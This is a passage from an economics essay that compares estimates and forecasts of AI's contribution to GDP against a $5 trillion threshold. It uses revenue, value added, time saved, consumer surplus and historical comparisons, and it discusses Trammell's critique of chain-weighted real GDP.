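The forecasts Cunningham collected vary widely. The first five below are increases in annual productivity or output growth, while the figures for GATE and for a model by Korinek and Suh are total growth rates.

| Forecast | Growth per year | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | +0.07 points | AI takes over 4.6% of tasks in ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | +0.15 points | AI affects about 10% of GDP; labour cost savings rise from 25% to 40% over several decades |
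| Aghion and Bunel | +0.68 to 1.3 points | Acemoglu's formula with higher inputs, or a boom like those from electricity and computers |
| Goldman Sachs | +1.5 points | AI could replace up to a quarter of current work; no robots |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | +2.8 points | All cognitive workers become 30% more productive, and innovation speeds up |
| Korinek and Suh | 18% in total | AI can do all work within 20 years |
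| GATE | 30% in total | Very large investment in chips; AI can eventually do all work |

At the lower end, ordinary disagreements about the inputs multiply into a very large disagreement about the productivity gain. The gain in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues is about twenty times the gain in their modest scenario, but no single input is more than three times as large. AI affects 2.5 times as many tasks, people use it for three times as much of the work in those tasks, and the saving from each use, measured in logarithms, is about 2.7 times as large.

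Adoption may be the hardest of these to predict. If Americans used AI for 20% of the affected work in the substantial scenario instead of 40%, the productivity gain would fall by about half, and the GDP gain would probably drop below 5%. Goldman Sachs found that productivity booms from past technologies tended to start about 20 years after the breakthrough, when around half of businesses had adopted it. GATE doesn't model this delay.

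Robotics matters more for the highest forecasts. Korinek and colleagues leave it out, so AI in their model can never affect more than the 62% of US work that is done in cognitive occupations. By Trammell and Korinek's formula, with an elasticity of 0.5, free AI that did all of that work and nothing else would raise output at most sevenfold, and growth would slow as the economy approached that limit. GATE has no explicit model of robots either, but it counts physical tasks among those that AI will eventually automate, which amounts to assuming that the robots will be built.

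*The AI Industrial Explosion* considers an economy in which free robots or AIs have replaced every worker. Growth then depends on how quickly the existing factories, machines and infrastructure can produce more of themselves. Steel production requires ore and electricity, machines require steel, and factories require machines. Equipment that wears out also has to be replaced. The paper calculates the maximum growth rate by adding up these requirements across 398 US industries, assuming that the economy reinvests everything it produces. Real economies would grow more slowly because they also have to feed and house people.

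The elasticity between tasks hardly affects whether AI reaches 5% of GDP, though it gets the most attention in debates about explosive growth. In the substantial scenario, bottlenecks reduce the productivity gain from 3.2% to 2.9%. An economist who expects bottlenecks to prevent 30% growth could still expect AI to add $5 trillion a year within a decade.

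## Estimating how much output AI adds today

No statistical office publishes a figure for what AI adds to world output, because that depends on what the world would have produced without AI. Researchers approximate it from things they can observe, such as AI companies' sales, data centres' electricity use, or the payment people would accept to give up chatbots for a month. Recent estimates mostly fall between $100 billion and $450 billion a year, far below $5 trillion. But they measure different things, and several could be a long way from AI's true contribution to GDP.

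### What customers pay

Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI had $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that rate, the two companies would take in about $108 billion a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites estimates for the whole generative AI industry of about $175 billion a year in June and nearly $200 billion by August, about 4% of the $5 trillion threshold.

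Most published figures are run rates, which scale up recent revenue to a full year, and they are easy to get wrong. Investors thought OpenAI's run rate had reached $70 billion in September because they applied reported growth of 70% to an August estimate of $40 billion. The true figure was about $50 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also count cloud sales differently. When a customer buys access through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

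Adding up the revenue of every company involved in AI would count some output twice, just as adding a miller's sales to a baker's counts the flour twice. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. That spending equals more than half of Anthropic's revenue in the same period, and much of it is also revenue for the company's cloud suppliers.

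Even without double counting, AI companies' revenue is a poor guide to how much output AI adds. Suppose a company pays translators $100, then switches to an AI system that costs $10 to run and is sold at that cost. If the translators find other work worth $100, the economy gains $90, or nine times the AI company's revenue. If the system cost $95 instead, the economy would gain only $5, even though the AI company's revenue would rise to $95.

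Revenue is still useful for tracking the direction of change, because it is available quickly and customers don't usually keep paying for something useless. OpenAI and Anthropic each grew their revenue by almost half in the third quarter. If the whole market tripled every year, it would pass $5 trillion in about three years, but You and Bye warn that extrapolating this far is very naive.

### The AI sector's value added

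*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates the value that AI adds in the United States, which the paper calls "AI GDP". Korinek and McKelvey imagine that all the country's data centres and AI laboratories are on an island that buys electricity and labour from the mainland. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it buys.

One estimate starts from the electricity that AI data centres use, works out how many hours of chip time it could power, and multiplies those hours by the price of renting the chips. For 2025 this gives $219 billion of computing. The estimate assumes that developers use half of it for research and training, which it treats as investment, and half to run AI systems for users. It adds a 50% markup to the second half because AI companies charge more than the computing costs them.

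| Component, 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Research and training | 109.6 |
| AI services | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour | −11.3 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

The total was $42 billion in 2023 and $102 billion in 2024, so it has been growing by about 145% a year. The assumption about how developers divide their computing is mostly guesswork, but it has little effect on the total. If two-thirds of computing went to running AI systems, the total would rise only to about $265 billion.

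The figure for AI services looks more doubtful. OpenAI and Anthropic, by far the largest specialist AI developers, had a combined revenue run rate of only $30 billion worldwide at the end of 2025. Part of the difference is free use, which Korinek and McKelvey deliberately include at an estimated price. Another part is presumably AI that large technology companies run for their own purposes.

Korinek and McKelvey's $250 billion estimate measures the size of the AI sector, not how much AI raised US GDP. If a law firm spends $1 million on AI and charges its clients the same fees as before, its value added falls by $1 million, which cancels out the AI company's sale. GDP rises only if the firm gets more done, or if it needs fewer people and they produce something elsewhere. The benefit to everyone outside the AI sector could be much larger or smaller than $250 billion.

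### Building data centres and using them

Investment in AI can raise GDP before anyone uses the AI for useful work. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* calculates that AI-related investment raised US GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. It compares this with railway investment, which peaked at 2.6% of US GDP in 1854. *AI capex and the ‘wealth effect’ from tech stocks (like Nvidia)* (Edwards, 2026) reports that analysts attribute a third of US growth to the combined effect of AI investment and extra spending by people whose technology shares have risen.

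The White House suggests that its 1.3% figure rules out the lowest forecasts of AI's effect on GDP, such as Acemoglu's. This confuses two kinds of contribution. Acemoglu forecast what people would gain by using AI, whereas a data centre adds to GDP while under construction, even if it later turns out to be useless. Without AI, some of the builders and electricians would have worked on other projects, and what they would have produced there belongs on the no-AI path. Only the net increase in output should count towards the $5 trillion threshold.

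Much of the equipment also comes from abroad, and GDP excludes imports. US investment in computers has nearly tripled since 2023 to about $400 billion a year, but net imports of computers have risen to almost the same amount, offsetting nearly all of that investment in GDP. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) shows that this offset is partly an accounting error. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, pays foreign companies to make them, and usually sells them to foreign server makers.

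Suppose Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made in Taiwan and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. An American data centre then buys it as part of a server for $50,000. The US accounts record $50,000 of investment and subtract $50,000 of imports, so the net effect on GDP is zero. They should also record a $30,000 export for the value Nvidia added. But statisticians measure goods exports from customs records, which omit this sale because the chip wasn't shipped from the United States.

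Apple mostly avoids this problem. When the company imports an iPhone and sells it to an American, the import price covers only what Apple paid the manufacturer, so Apple's markup stays in US GDP.

Epoch AI estimates that the missing income made US growth look about 0.3 percentage points too low over the past year. If Nvidia kept growing at its current pace, the error could reach almost two points a year by the end of 2028. Taiwan's statisticians correctly leave Nvidia's markup out of Taiwanese GDP, so gross world product (GWP) omits it too. The income appears in gross domestic income, which measures US output by adding up what people and companies earn, but that series has larger errors.

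An international standard from 2025 would fix the problem, but the US Bureau of Economic Analysis took five years to implement the last such update. Adding the missing income would not bring AI much closer to the threshold of $5 trillion a year. Epoch AI estimates the missing income at roughly $30 billion a quarter in 2025, or $120 billion a year, and it comes from designing the chips rather than using them.

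Fortune (2025) reports a similar complaint from economists at Goldman Sachs. They calculated that AI infrastructure had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, most of it missing from official figures. This estimate, too, mainly measures the building of AI.

### Productivity statistics and time saved

If people were getting much more done with AI, total factor productivity (TFP) should eventually grow faster. So far, US TFP growth "shows no break from recent levels", according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), last updated in August.

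That is weak evidence that AI has added nothing. The White House points out that many of the productivity gains of the 1990s came from technology that companies had bought in the 1970s and 1980s. Because TFP is a remainder, a loss elsewhere could also hide a gain from AI. And when a company buys AI servers, growth accounting attributes part of the extra output to capital, so even a perfect TFP figure would leave out some of AI's contribution.

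Another approach is to ask people how much they use AI at work. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that Americans use generative AI in 1–7% of their working hours. This is time spent using AI, not time saved.

If AI cuts the cost of the work it is used for by 26%, as in the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, an hour with AI does the work of 1.35 hours without it. If labour earns 60% of income in a $30 trillion US economy, the extra work is worth between about $60 billion and $440 billion a year. To add $5 trillion a year worldwide at the same saving, people would have to use AI for about 22% of all paid work, weighted by pay.

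This calculation counts the use of free chatbots, which revenue figures leave out. But it assumes that people do something equally productive with the time they save, and it relies on them to remember how long they used AI. It also works badly for AI agents. If someone spends five minutes giving an agent a job that would have taken a day, the survey records five minutes of AI use, and assuming a saving of 26% would greatly underestimate the time saved. As agents take over longer tasks, surveys of hours will become less informative.

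Company surveys are currently no substitute. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) notes that British surveys ask businesses whether they have adopted AI but not how much they spend on it. One of these surveys runs only every three years.

### Free services and consumer surplus

GDP mostly counts things that people pay for, and most people who use AI pay nothing for it. In May 2025, ChatGPT had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard plan and 400 million weekly users, according to the figures Coyle and Poquiz use. GDP also leaves out unpaid work at home, such as cooking or childcare. If a parent stops paying a tutor $50 a week and teaches the child with a free chatbot, the family may be better off, but measured output falls by that amount until the tutor finds other work.

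Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to its users and what they pay for it. A research programme called GDP-B (the B stands for "benefits") tries to measure it with surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked AI users whether they would give up all tools like ChatGPT for a month in exchange for a sum picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They used the share who accepted each offer to estimate how much compensation people would need.

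In March 2026 the average valuation was $124.50 a month. Multiplying this by 115 million adult users and 12 months gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year in the United States. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates that the surplus had risen to $183 billion by July, from $116 billion a year earlier. The average valuation fell slightly after March, so all of the growth since then came from new users.

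The average depends heavily on a minority of users who value AI highly. Half of all users would have given up AI for about $11.50 a month, and if everyone valued it at that amount, the total would be only $16 billion. But 12% refused even $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cut off the calculation at $500, so the true average could be higher. The question is also hypothetical, and people might answer differently if offered real money.

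Consumer surplus can't count towards Davidson's threshold as he wrote it, because it isn't part of GDP. Adding it to an estimate of AI's effect on GDP could count some benefits twice, because nearly half of the people surveyed use AI at work and some of the value they place on it may already be included in their employers' output. Including consumer surplus would also call for a higher threshold, since almost everything people buy is worth more to them than its price. Even by this generous measure, AI is far from $5 trillion a year, which would require about 3.3 billion people to value it as much as the average American user does.

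The table compares the latest estimates with the threshold. They overlap, so adding them together would be a mistake.

| Estimate | Amount per year | Area | Share of $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, third quarter of 2026, annualised | $108 billion | World | 2% |
| Generative AI sales, mid-2026 | $175–200 billion | World | 4% |
| AI sector's value added, 2025 | $250 billion | United States | 5% |
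| Time saved at work, rough calculation | $60–440 billion | United States | 1–9% |
| Consumer surplus, July 2026 | $183 billion | United States | 4% |

The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying the American figures by four gives a rough upper limit for the world, assuming that other countries don't use AI more heavily. The highest estimate of time saved would then be worth about $1.8 trillion. AI has probably not reached $5 trillion a year yet, unless agents are already doing far more than these surveys can detect.

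### Railways and steam as yardsticks

Economic historians have tried to measure how much earlier technologies added to output. By some of their estimates, a 5% gain is large, even for a technology that people compare with the steam engine.

In 1964, the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how much American railways added to output by calculating how much more it would have cost to move the same freight in 1890 by river, canal and wagon. He included the cost of slower deliveries and of canals that froze in winter. This extra cost is called the social saving. Fogel put it at less than 5% of US output, sixty years after the first railways opened, which surprised people who thought the country could hardly have developed without them.

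Estimates of how much railways added to output depend on the method. In 2016 Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck estimated their effect on the value of farmland, which was worth more if farmers could reach distant markets cheaply. They concluded that losing the railways would have reduced output by about 3.2% through agriculture alone. Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg later looked at manufacturing and found that productivity across the economy would have been about a quarter lower without railways. Their estimate is much larger because it allows for factories that were too small until railways brought them customers, and whose extra output was worth much more than the inputs needed to produce it. Fogel's method assumes that such opportunities don't exist.

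The economic historian Nicholas Crafts used a form of growth accounting to measure steam power's effect on productivity in Britain, adding the contribution of investment in steam engines, railways and steamships to that of improvements in the technology itself. He estimated in 2004 that steam raised annual productivity growth by only 0.01–0.02 percentage points before 1830, 0.2 points from 1830 to 1850, and 0.4 points from 1850 to 1870. On these estimates, the cumulative gain reached 5% around 1850, about 80 years after James Watt patented his improved engine.

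Crafts's approach could miss changes in how people organised their work. Coyle and Poquiz make a similar point about official statistics. Tables of what industries bought and sold would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not that production had moved from cottages into factories. AI's effect on how businesses operate might be just as hard to see.

Computers seem to have had a larger effect than Fogel found for railways. The White House cites a 2010 study that implies information technology had raised US GDP by about 14%. If AI reached 5% of world output by the early 2030s, within about a decade of ChatGPT's release, its effect would have grown far faster than steam's, even if annual GDP growth barely changed.

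Fogel's method would be difficult to apply to AI. If customers pay $200 billion a year for AI, a social saving of $5 trillion would require the same work to cost $5.2 trillion without it, or 26 times as much. This is plausible for some tasks, since a person might charge hundreds of dollars for a report that AI writes for a few dollars. But most customers would never have ordered the report at the human price, and Fogel's method calculates the saving as if they all would have. The resulting error is small for wheat, which people needed to move anyway, but large for something that has suddenly become almost free.

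Korinek and McKelvey's figures show how much adjusting for quality can inflate estimates of AI output. They estimate that the price of AI output of a given quality falls by about 94% a year. After adjusting for this, they put AI GDP in 2025 at $31 trillion in 2023 dollars, which is more than the entire US economy produces. Taken literally, this figure would put AI at about six times Davidson's threshold of $5 trillion a year. They don't take it literally. They say that even if all the improvements in quality passed directly into final goods, US growth would have been at most two percentage points higher in 2024 and four points higher in 2025.

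### Crediting AI with unexplained growth

Davidson proposes crediting AI with any acceleration in growth that other factors don't explain. This would avoid most of these problems, but a 5% gain spread over ten years adds only about 0.5 percentage points to annual growth.

Suppose that annual growth averages 3% with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and that each year is independent of the last. Growth of 20% would then be more than 11 standard deviations above average, far too high to be explained by normal variation. Detecting a rise of 0.5 points in average growth at the usual threshold of two standard errors would require about 72 years of data from before the change and another 72 from after it. With only ten years on each side, the margin of error would be about 1.3 points in either direction.

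More data wouldn't be enough, either, because other things change over such long periods. If AI added 0.5 points while an ageing population subtracted 0.5, growth would stay the same. If a trade agreement and a fall in energy prices each added a little, their effects might be attributed to AI. Errors in the statistics also matter. The Nvidia gap alone is 0.3 points a year in the United States, more than half the effect a forecaster would be looking for.

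A forecaster judging whether AI has passed the $5 trillion threshold would therefore do better to add up its effects on particular kinds of work, using evidence on how much people use AI and what it saves them. The estimate would be uncertain, but it would measure the effects of AI specifically.

### The Stanford tracker

Growth is only one of the places where a transformation might show up. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus proposed six signs that the economy was approaching a "singularity", a point after which growth would keep accelerating as computers and AI improved:

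- Companies can easily replace labour with capital.
- Productivity grows faster.
- Owners of capital receive a rising share of income.
- Capital grows faster than output.
- Computers and software make up a rising share of capital.
- More productivity growth goes unrecorded in official statistics.

He concluded at the time that the singularity was not near.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates this exercise every month for the United States. Its tracker, first called the Takeoff Tracker and now the Transformation Tracker, uses Nordhaus's signs about productivity, capital's share of income, and computers and software. It leaves out his first and last signs because they are hard to measure regularly. It also leaves out the ratio of capital to output, which could rise early in a transformation as companies build data centres and then fall as each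 machine produces more. The tracker adds other indicators, such as interest rates, which should rise if people expect to be much richer and so see less reason to save.

For each of its 12 indicators, the lab fits a trend to data from before 2020, usually starting in 1997. It then simulates the range of values that would be normal if the trend had stopped in 2010. A recent value at or above the 95th percentile of that range counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence. Values at or below the 20th percentile count as evidence against it. These were the results on 1 July 2026:

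| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP, labour productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share of income along supply chains |

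The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation". Four indicators now show mild evidence, up from three in May. The new one is interest rates, which can rise for many reasons besides AI.

Six of the 12 indicators show at least mild evidence, compared with the two or three expected by chance. But the simulations inflate this count by assuming that trends stopped in 2010, so any indicator that kept rising at its old pace will eventually look unusual. Both indicators with strong evidence have been rising since long before generative AI existed. The researchers chose this assumption deliberately, since a trend that persists for decades could lead to a transformation, but it makes the tracker less useful for identifying AI's effects.

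The tracker is also designed to detect explosive growth, so its indicators for output and productivity could easily stay neutral even if AI passed Davidson's lower threshold.

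## Whether real GDP can register a transformation

In his August 2026 essay *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, the economist Philip Trammell argues that technology could make people vastly better off while real GDP grew no faster than it does today, or even more slowly. Measured growth might therefore stay normal even during a change far larger than Davidson's lower threshold. Better data could in principle fix the gaps described in the last section, such as free chatbots and the Nvidia income that Epoch AI found missing from US statistics. But Trammell's objection would remain even if statisticians measured every price and quantity perfectly, because it concerns how they combine thousands of different goods into one number.

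### How statisticians combine different goods

Suppose a country bakes 100 loaves of bread a year at $1 each and makes one computer, which costs $100. Some years later it still bakes 100 loaves at $1 each, but it makes ten computers at $10 each. At the old prices, output has risen from $200 to $1,100, or by a factor of 5.5. At the new prices, it has risen from $110 to $200, or by a factor of 1.8.

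The US Bureau of Economic Analysis used to value every year's output at the prices of a single base year. It stopped in 1996, partly because computer prices had fallen so far that its growth figures depended heavily on the choice of base year, according to a commenter on the LessWrong post *What do GDP growth curves really mean*. The Bureau now uses chain-weighting, which in effect makes every year a base year. As Horii (2025) explains in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, statisticians compare each year only with the one before, once at the earlier year's prices and once at the later year's, and take the geometric average of the two results. They then multiply the yearly growth factors to get real GDP over a longer period. Advanced countries generally chain their figures in some way, according to *To chain or not to chain?*, though they don't all use the American average.

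Over a short enough period, the result is a weighted average:

real growth = sum over all goods of (share of spending × growth in quantity)

If a good accounts for 20% of spending, a 1% rise in its quantity adds 0.2% to real GDP. In the example, computers account for half of spending at both dates, so making ten times as many raises real GDP by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

### When the average tracks welfare

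Trammell shows that this average measures how well off consumers are if everyone has the same tastes and those tastes are homothetic, meaning that people divide their spending between goods in the same proportions however rich they are. A single function U can then rank every basket of goods, and U doubles if the quantity of everything doubles. Since prices reflect how much buyers value one more unit of each good, the growth of U is exactly the weighted average above.

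Real people don't meet either condition. In Trammell's example, Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than someone who is starving. Higher real GDP then doesn't necessarily mean that people are better off, and the total depends on the order in which things happen. In an Epoch AI podcast from October 2025, Trammell imagined two histories of the United States that are identical, atom for atom, in 1950 and again in 2025. In one, the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Chain-weighting could give the two histories different growth figures for those 75 years, so he concluded that real GDP "is not a quantity".

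This matters most when progress comes from new goods, because people can benefit only so much from more of the old ones. Trammell argues in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that a typical person would be worse off with unlimited amounts of everything on sale in London in 1500 than with enough of what was on sale there in 2025. According to a passage that James Pethokoukis quotes in *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, the banker Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, died of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today.

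### Food and string quartets

Trammell's main example is an economy that at first produces only food. Food output, and therefore real GDP, grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. Once there are more than a handful of performances, their number grows by 1% a year, while food production continues as before.

The spending shares depend on how quickly people get tired of each good. In a simple version of Trammell's formula, c units of either good give a person c/(1 + c) units of satisfaction. One unit gives 0.5, nine units give 0.9, and no amount gives more than 1. A small addition is worth 1/(1 + c)² per unit to the buyer, so spending on each good is proportional to c/(1 + c)². The table starts when people have one unit of food and a tenth of a unit of quartets.

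| | Year 0 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of food | 1 | 11.5 | 131.5 |
| Units of quartets | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Share of spending on food | 75% | 38% | 4% |
| Share of spending on quartets | 25% | 62% | 96% |
| Real GDP growth | 4.0% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Real GDP (year 0 = 1) | 1 | 5.4 | 12.3 |
| Real GDP without quartets (year 0 = 1) | 1 | 11.5 | 131.5 |
| Satisfaction | 0.59 | 1.06 | 1.21 |
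| Satisfaction without quartets | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

This is the Baumol effect again, except that here it starts with an invention. By year 50, people are better off than any amount of food alone could make them, yet real GDP has grown less than half as much as it would have without the quartets. By year 100, it has grown only about a tenth as much. (The arrival of the quartets before year 0 would have given real GDP a one-off boost of about a third, which is far too small to close the gap.)

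The result is even stranger if quartets gradually disappear after year 100 while food production stays constant. Because quartets account for almost all spending when the decline begins, real GDP falls by a further 97%, to about a third of its level in year 0, even though people now have 131 times as much food as they did then. An economy that never had quartets would end up with the same food and nothing else, but its real GDP would be hundreds of times higher.

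Plenty of recent inventions, such as semiconductors, have grown much faster than older goods. But Trammell gives two reasons why an economy with more new goods could still have slower measured growth. Researchers have to spread their efforts over more products, so each one improves more slowly. And where companies learn by producing, a new good may improve slowly at first because they make so little of it.

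### An economy in which everything becomes free

In Trammell's second model, every good eventually becomes free. The goods form an endless queue, and one unit of the queue becomes free each year. As a good nears the front, the amount a given budget can buy rises faster and faster, until people can have as much of it as they like. He compares this to books, where anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they want for free, but readers spend their money on new books.

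Satisfaction from each good again has a ceiling. With the budget Trammell assumes, people buy only goods that are less than a year from becoming free. They buy −ln(i) units of a good that is i years from becoming free, and that good's share of their spending is proportional to −i × ln(i).

| Time until the good is free | Quantity bought | Spending on it (average good = 1) | Growth in quantity, per year |
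|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 years | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1,055% |
| 0.5 years | 0.69 | 1.39 | 289% |
| 0.1 years | 2.30 | 0.92 | 434% |
| 0.01 years | 4.61 | 0.18 | 2,171% |

In every row, spending multiplied by growth comes to 400%. Real GDP therefore grows by a constant 400% a year, even though the output of every good explodes. Once a good is free, people spend nothing on it, so the growth in its output has no weight in the average. The 400% figure is arbitrary. If the queue moved a hundred times more slowly, growth would be 4% a year.

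That also limits what the model can show about AI. If AI moved this economy through the same queue ten times as fast, GDP growth would also rise tenfold. Measured growth stays level only if AI changes which goods people get, or if technology was already following a path like this one. Trammell tentatively suggests that something similar helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady despite a long series of inventions.

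### What this means for the two thresholds

A test based on growth could fail to detect a transformation. Suppose AI doubled the output of every good that exists today each year, but people spent only 2% of their money on those goods and the other 98% on new ones whose output grew by 1% a year. Measured growth would be about 3%. Davidson would not count that as explosive growth, and the side that bet on fast growth in the wagers described earlier would lose. TFP would not help either, since it depends on measured output.

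Growth could also be misleadingly high. In the first example, a government could restore 5% growth in the long run by banning string quartets, even though the ban would make everyone worse off.

A new good's effect on real GDP also depends on its price when it first goes on sale. In the LessWrong thread, the commenter maximkazhenkov imagines a pill that adds 30 years of healthy life. If the pill is expensive at first and slowly gets cheaper, GDP rises a lot, because statisticians record large increases in the quantity of a costly product. If it is almost free from the start, it adds little, and GDP might even fall as people stop paying for other healthcare. He concludes that GDP growth "has slow takeoff built in as an assumption". This problem is less fundamental than Trammell's, because statisticians could correct for it if they knew what people would have paid for the pill. An abrupt AI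 takeoff would make it worse, however.

Whether AI has reached the $5 trillion threshold also depends on which year's prices the forecaster uses. Suppose the world spends $100 billion a year on translation, and AI multiplies the number of translations by 100 while cutting the price by 98%. The extra translations are worth $9.9 trillion at the old price, nearly twice the threshold, but $198 billion at the new price. If spending on translation rose steadily during the change, chain-weighting would give a gain of about $0.7 trillion in a $100 trillion economy.

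The range is much narrower when prices have changed less. If the number of translations rose by 50% and the price fell by 30%, the gain would be $50 billion at the old price and $35 billion at the new one. So AI's contribution is usually easier to measure over a few years than between 2026 and 2046. AI itself is an exception, because its price for a given quality falls so quickly, but most of a $5 trillion gain would have to appear elsewhere in the economy, where prices change more slowly.

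### What real GDP still gets right

Trammell accepts that people in countries with higher real GDP are nearly always better off, that years with higher GDP are usually better than recession years, and that later centuries have been both richer and better to live in. *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2010) confirmed the link between GDP and prosperity across countries, using an index that combines consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality. The index is highly correlated with GDP per person, although it puts Western Europe closer to the United States than GDP does, and many African and Latin American countries further behind.

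Trammell replies that all three patterns would hold even in a world where faster growth was always a bad sign. In one example, food output grows by 5% a year, string quartets by 5/2%, haircuts by 5/3%, and so on down a list of possible goods. If people invent the first n goods, GDP growth eventually settles at 5/n%. A future with ten goods is better than a future with two, but it grows at 0.5% a year instead of 2.5%. Even so, richer countries can buy more of whatever exists at the time, a bad harvest lowers both GDP and welfare, and both rise over the centuries. So we can't tell from the historical record which of two possible futures is better, the comparison AI forecasters usually care about.

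Another commenter on the LessWrong post defends chain-weighting because it "works locally in time". Over a short period, a change in real GDP measures what the extra goods were worth to their buyers, at the prices they paid. The commenter also thinks statisticians are right to give little weight to things that have become very cheap. For example, wine made in 2058 has an effectively infinite price today because nobody can buy it, and it will presumably be affordable in 2058, but that fall in price won't make 2058 an extraordinary year. The commenter grants that real GDP can't show how much life has improved since 1960 without further assumptions.

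That defence works well for a forecaster asking whether AI improved people's lives this year, but less well for one asking when the world became ten times richer, because answering the second question requires multiplying together many of these comparisons over short periods, each with different weights.

Horii offers a more favourable view of the long run. He shows that measured GDP can grow at a steady percentage rate for ever even if the quantity and quality of individual goods do not, and the number of new goods each year stays constant. For this to happen, new goods must keep arriving, each must get cheaper relative to newer ones as it ages, and people must spend little on very old ones. This growth is still meaningful in his main model, where it is closely related to how much extra money people would have needed, at the old prices and with only the old goods, to be as well off as they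 are now. GDP tends to understate that sum, which is infinite for someone who wouldn't agree to live 200 years ago for any amount of money.

Ordinary measurement errors can also hide a lot of progress. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) describes a study that used AI to track the quality of products in nearly a century of Sears catalogues. American consumption of goods grew 10.3-fold between 1900 and 1990 according to existing price indexes, but 39-fold after the study's adjustment for quality. The adjustment raises average growth from about 2.6% to 4.2% a year, a bigger increase than many economists expect from AI.

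### Why base-year prices are no cure

Going back to a fixed base year would remove the path dependence, since the same goods would always have the same total value. But it would give enormous weight to anything that was once expensive and is now abundant. Americans today would be extremely rich at the 1960 price of computing power, although nobody in 1960 would have paid that price for the billionth transistor in a phone. Trammell gives the example of someone turning the oceans into orange juice, which would enormously increase GDP at base-year prices, although the actual benefit would be free orange juice for people near a beach.

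### Robots that build robots

Despite all this, Trammell thinks full automation would probably raise measured growth a great deal. As in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, an economy whose robots can make everything, including more robots, can grow as fast as they reproduce:

growth rate = share of output saved × robots that one robot can build in a year

If each robot could build two more in a year and the economy used a quarter of its output for this, the number of robots would grow by 50% a year, and so would real GDP. Better technology would raise the rate further. Trammell uses octopuses, which can multiply 250,000-fold in a year with enough resources, as a lower bound on how fast reproduction can go. He expects robots could do better because they could divide the work between specialised factories, while an octopus egg has to build a whole octopus by itself.

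The formula assumes that people spend in the same proportions at every income, so the problem with new goods could make measured growth slower or faster than this. Trammell also argues, relying less on the formula, that if robots could do everything people do at 100 times the speed, they could fit the next thousand years of economic history into ten. This argument might fail if some inventions have to follow one another, or if robots take the economy in a direction it wouldn't otherwise have gone.

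He puts rough numbers on all of this. He sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply permanently limits GDP before growth has risen more than tenfold. His candidates include natural resources, historical artefacts, unspoilt beaches, flight paths for private jets, some aspects of government, and the human touch. In the remaining two-thirds of cases, he gives a one in four chance that growth peaks at less than ten times today's rate, and the same chance that it peaks at more than a trillion times today's rate. The chance that growth never gets beyond ten times its current rate is therefore

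1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2.

By "peak" he means a rate that lasts long enough for GDP to grow at least tenfold. Ten times today's rate is also Davidson's standard for explosive growth, so Trammell gives even odds that the world ever sustains such growth. He was slightly more confident on the Epoch AI podcast ten months earlier, when he thought a tenfold acceleration within about 50 years was more likely than not.

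New goods account for only part of his doubt and belong mainly to the one-sixth that comes from the second term, along with slow adoption and regulation. He said in the podcast that it would be "pretty weird" if new goods kept growth at today's level indefinitely, but that they could plausibly do so for a while after the world had begun to look remarkably different. Even some of his fixed limits, such as beaches and artefacts, would restrain GDP but little else. By his reasoning, a government could make GDP explode again by banning people from renting them out.

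### What to measure instead

Trammell doesn't think any single number can replace real GDP, and suggests different measures for different questions. He would track energy consumption to find out how fast civilisation is using up the resources available to it. Energy use is easy to add up and doesn't depend on prices or tastes, and Barnett's bet with Ted Sanders already includes it. But energy use would barely reflect a cure for cancer, and could stay flat while chips became much more efficient.

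For how well off people are, Trammell favours a measure that he developed with Charles Jones. It uses the value of a statistical life, which economists work out from what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000, the implied value of a life is $10 million. People might pay more to stay alive because their lives have got better, or because they have become richer and will miss the money less. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, use interest rates to separate the two:

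growth in lifetime welfare = growth in the value of a statistical life + rate at which people discount the future − interest rate

For the United States between 1940 and 2024, their main estimate is 6.0% + 1% − 4.7% = 2.3% a year, which makes life about seven times as good by 2024. A standard calculation based on consumption gives only a doubling. The new measure needs no price index, so it avoids the problem of comparing old goods with new ones.

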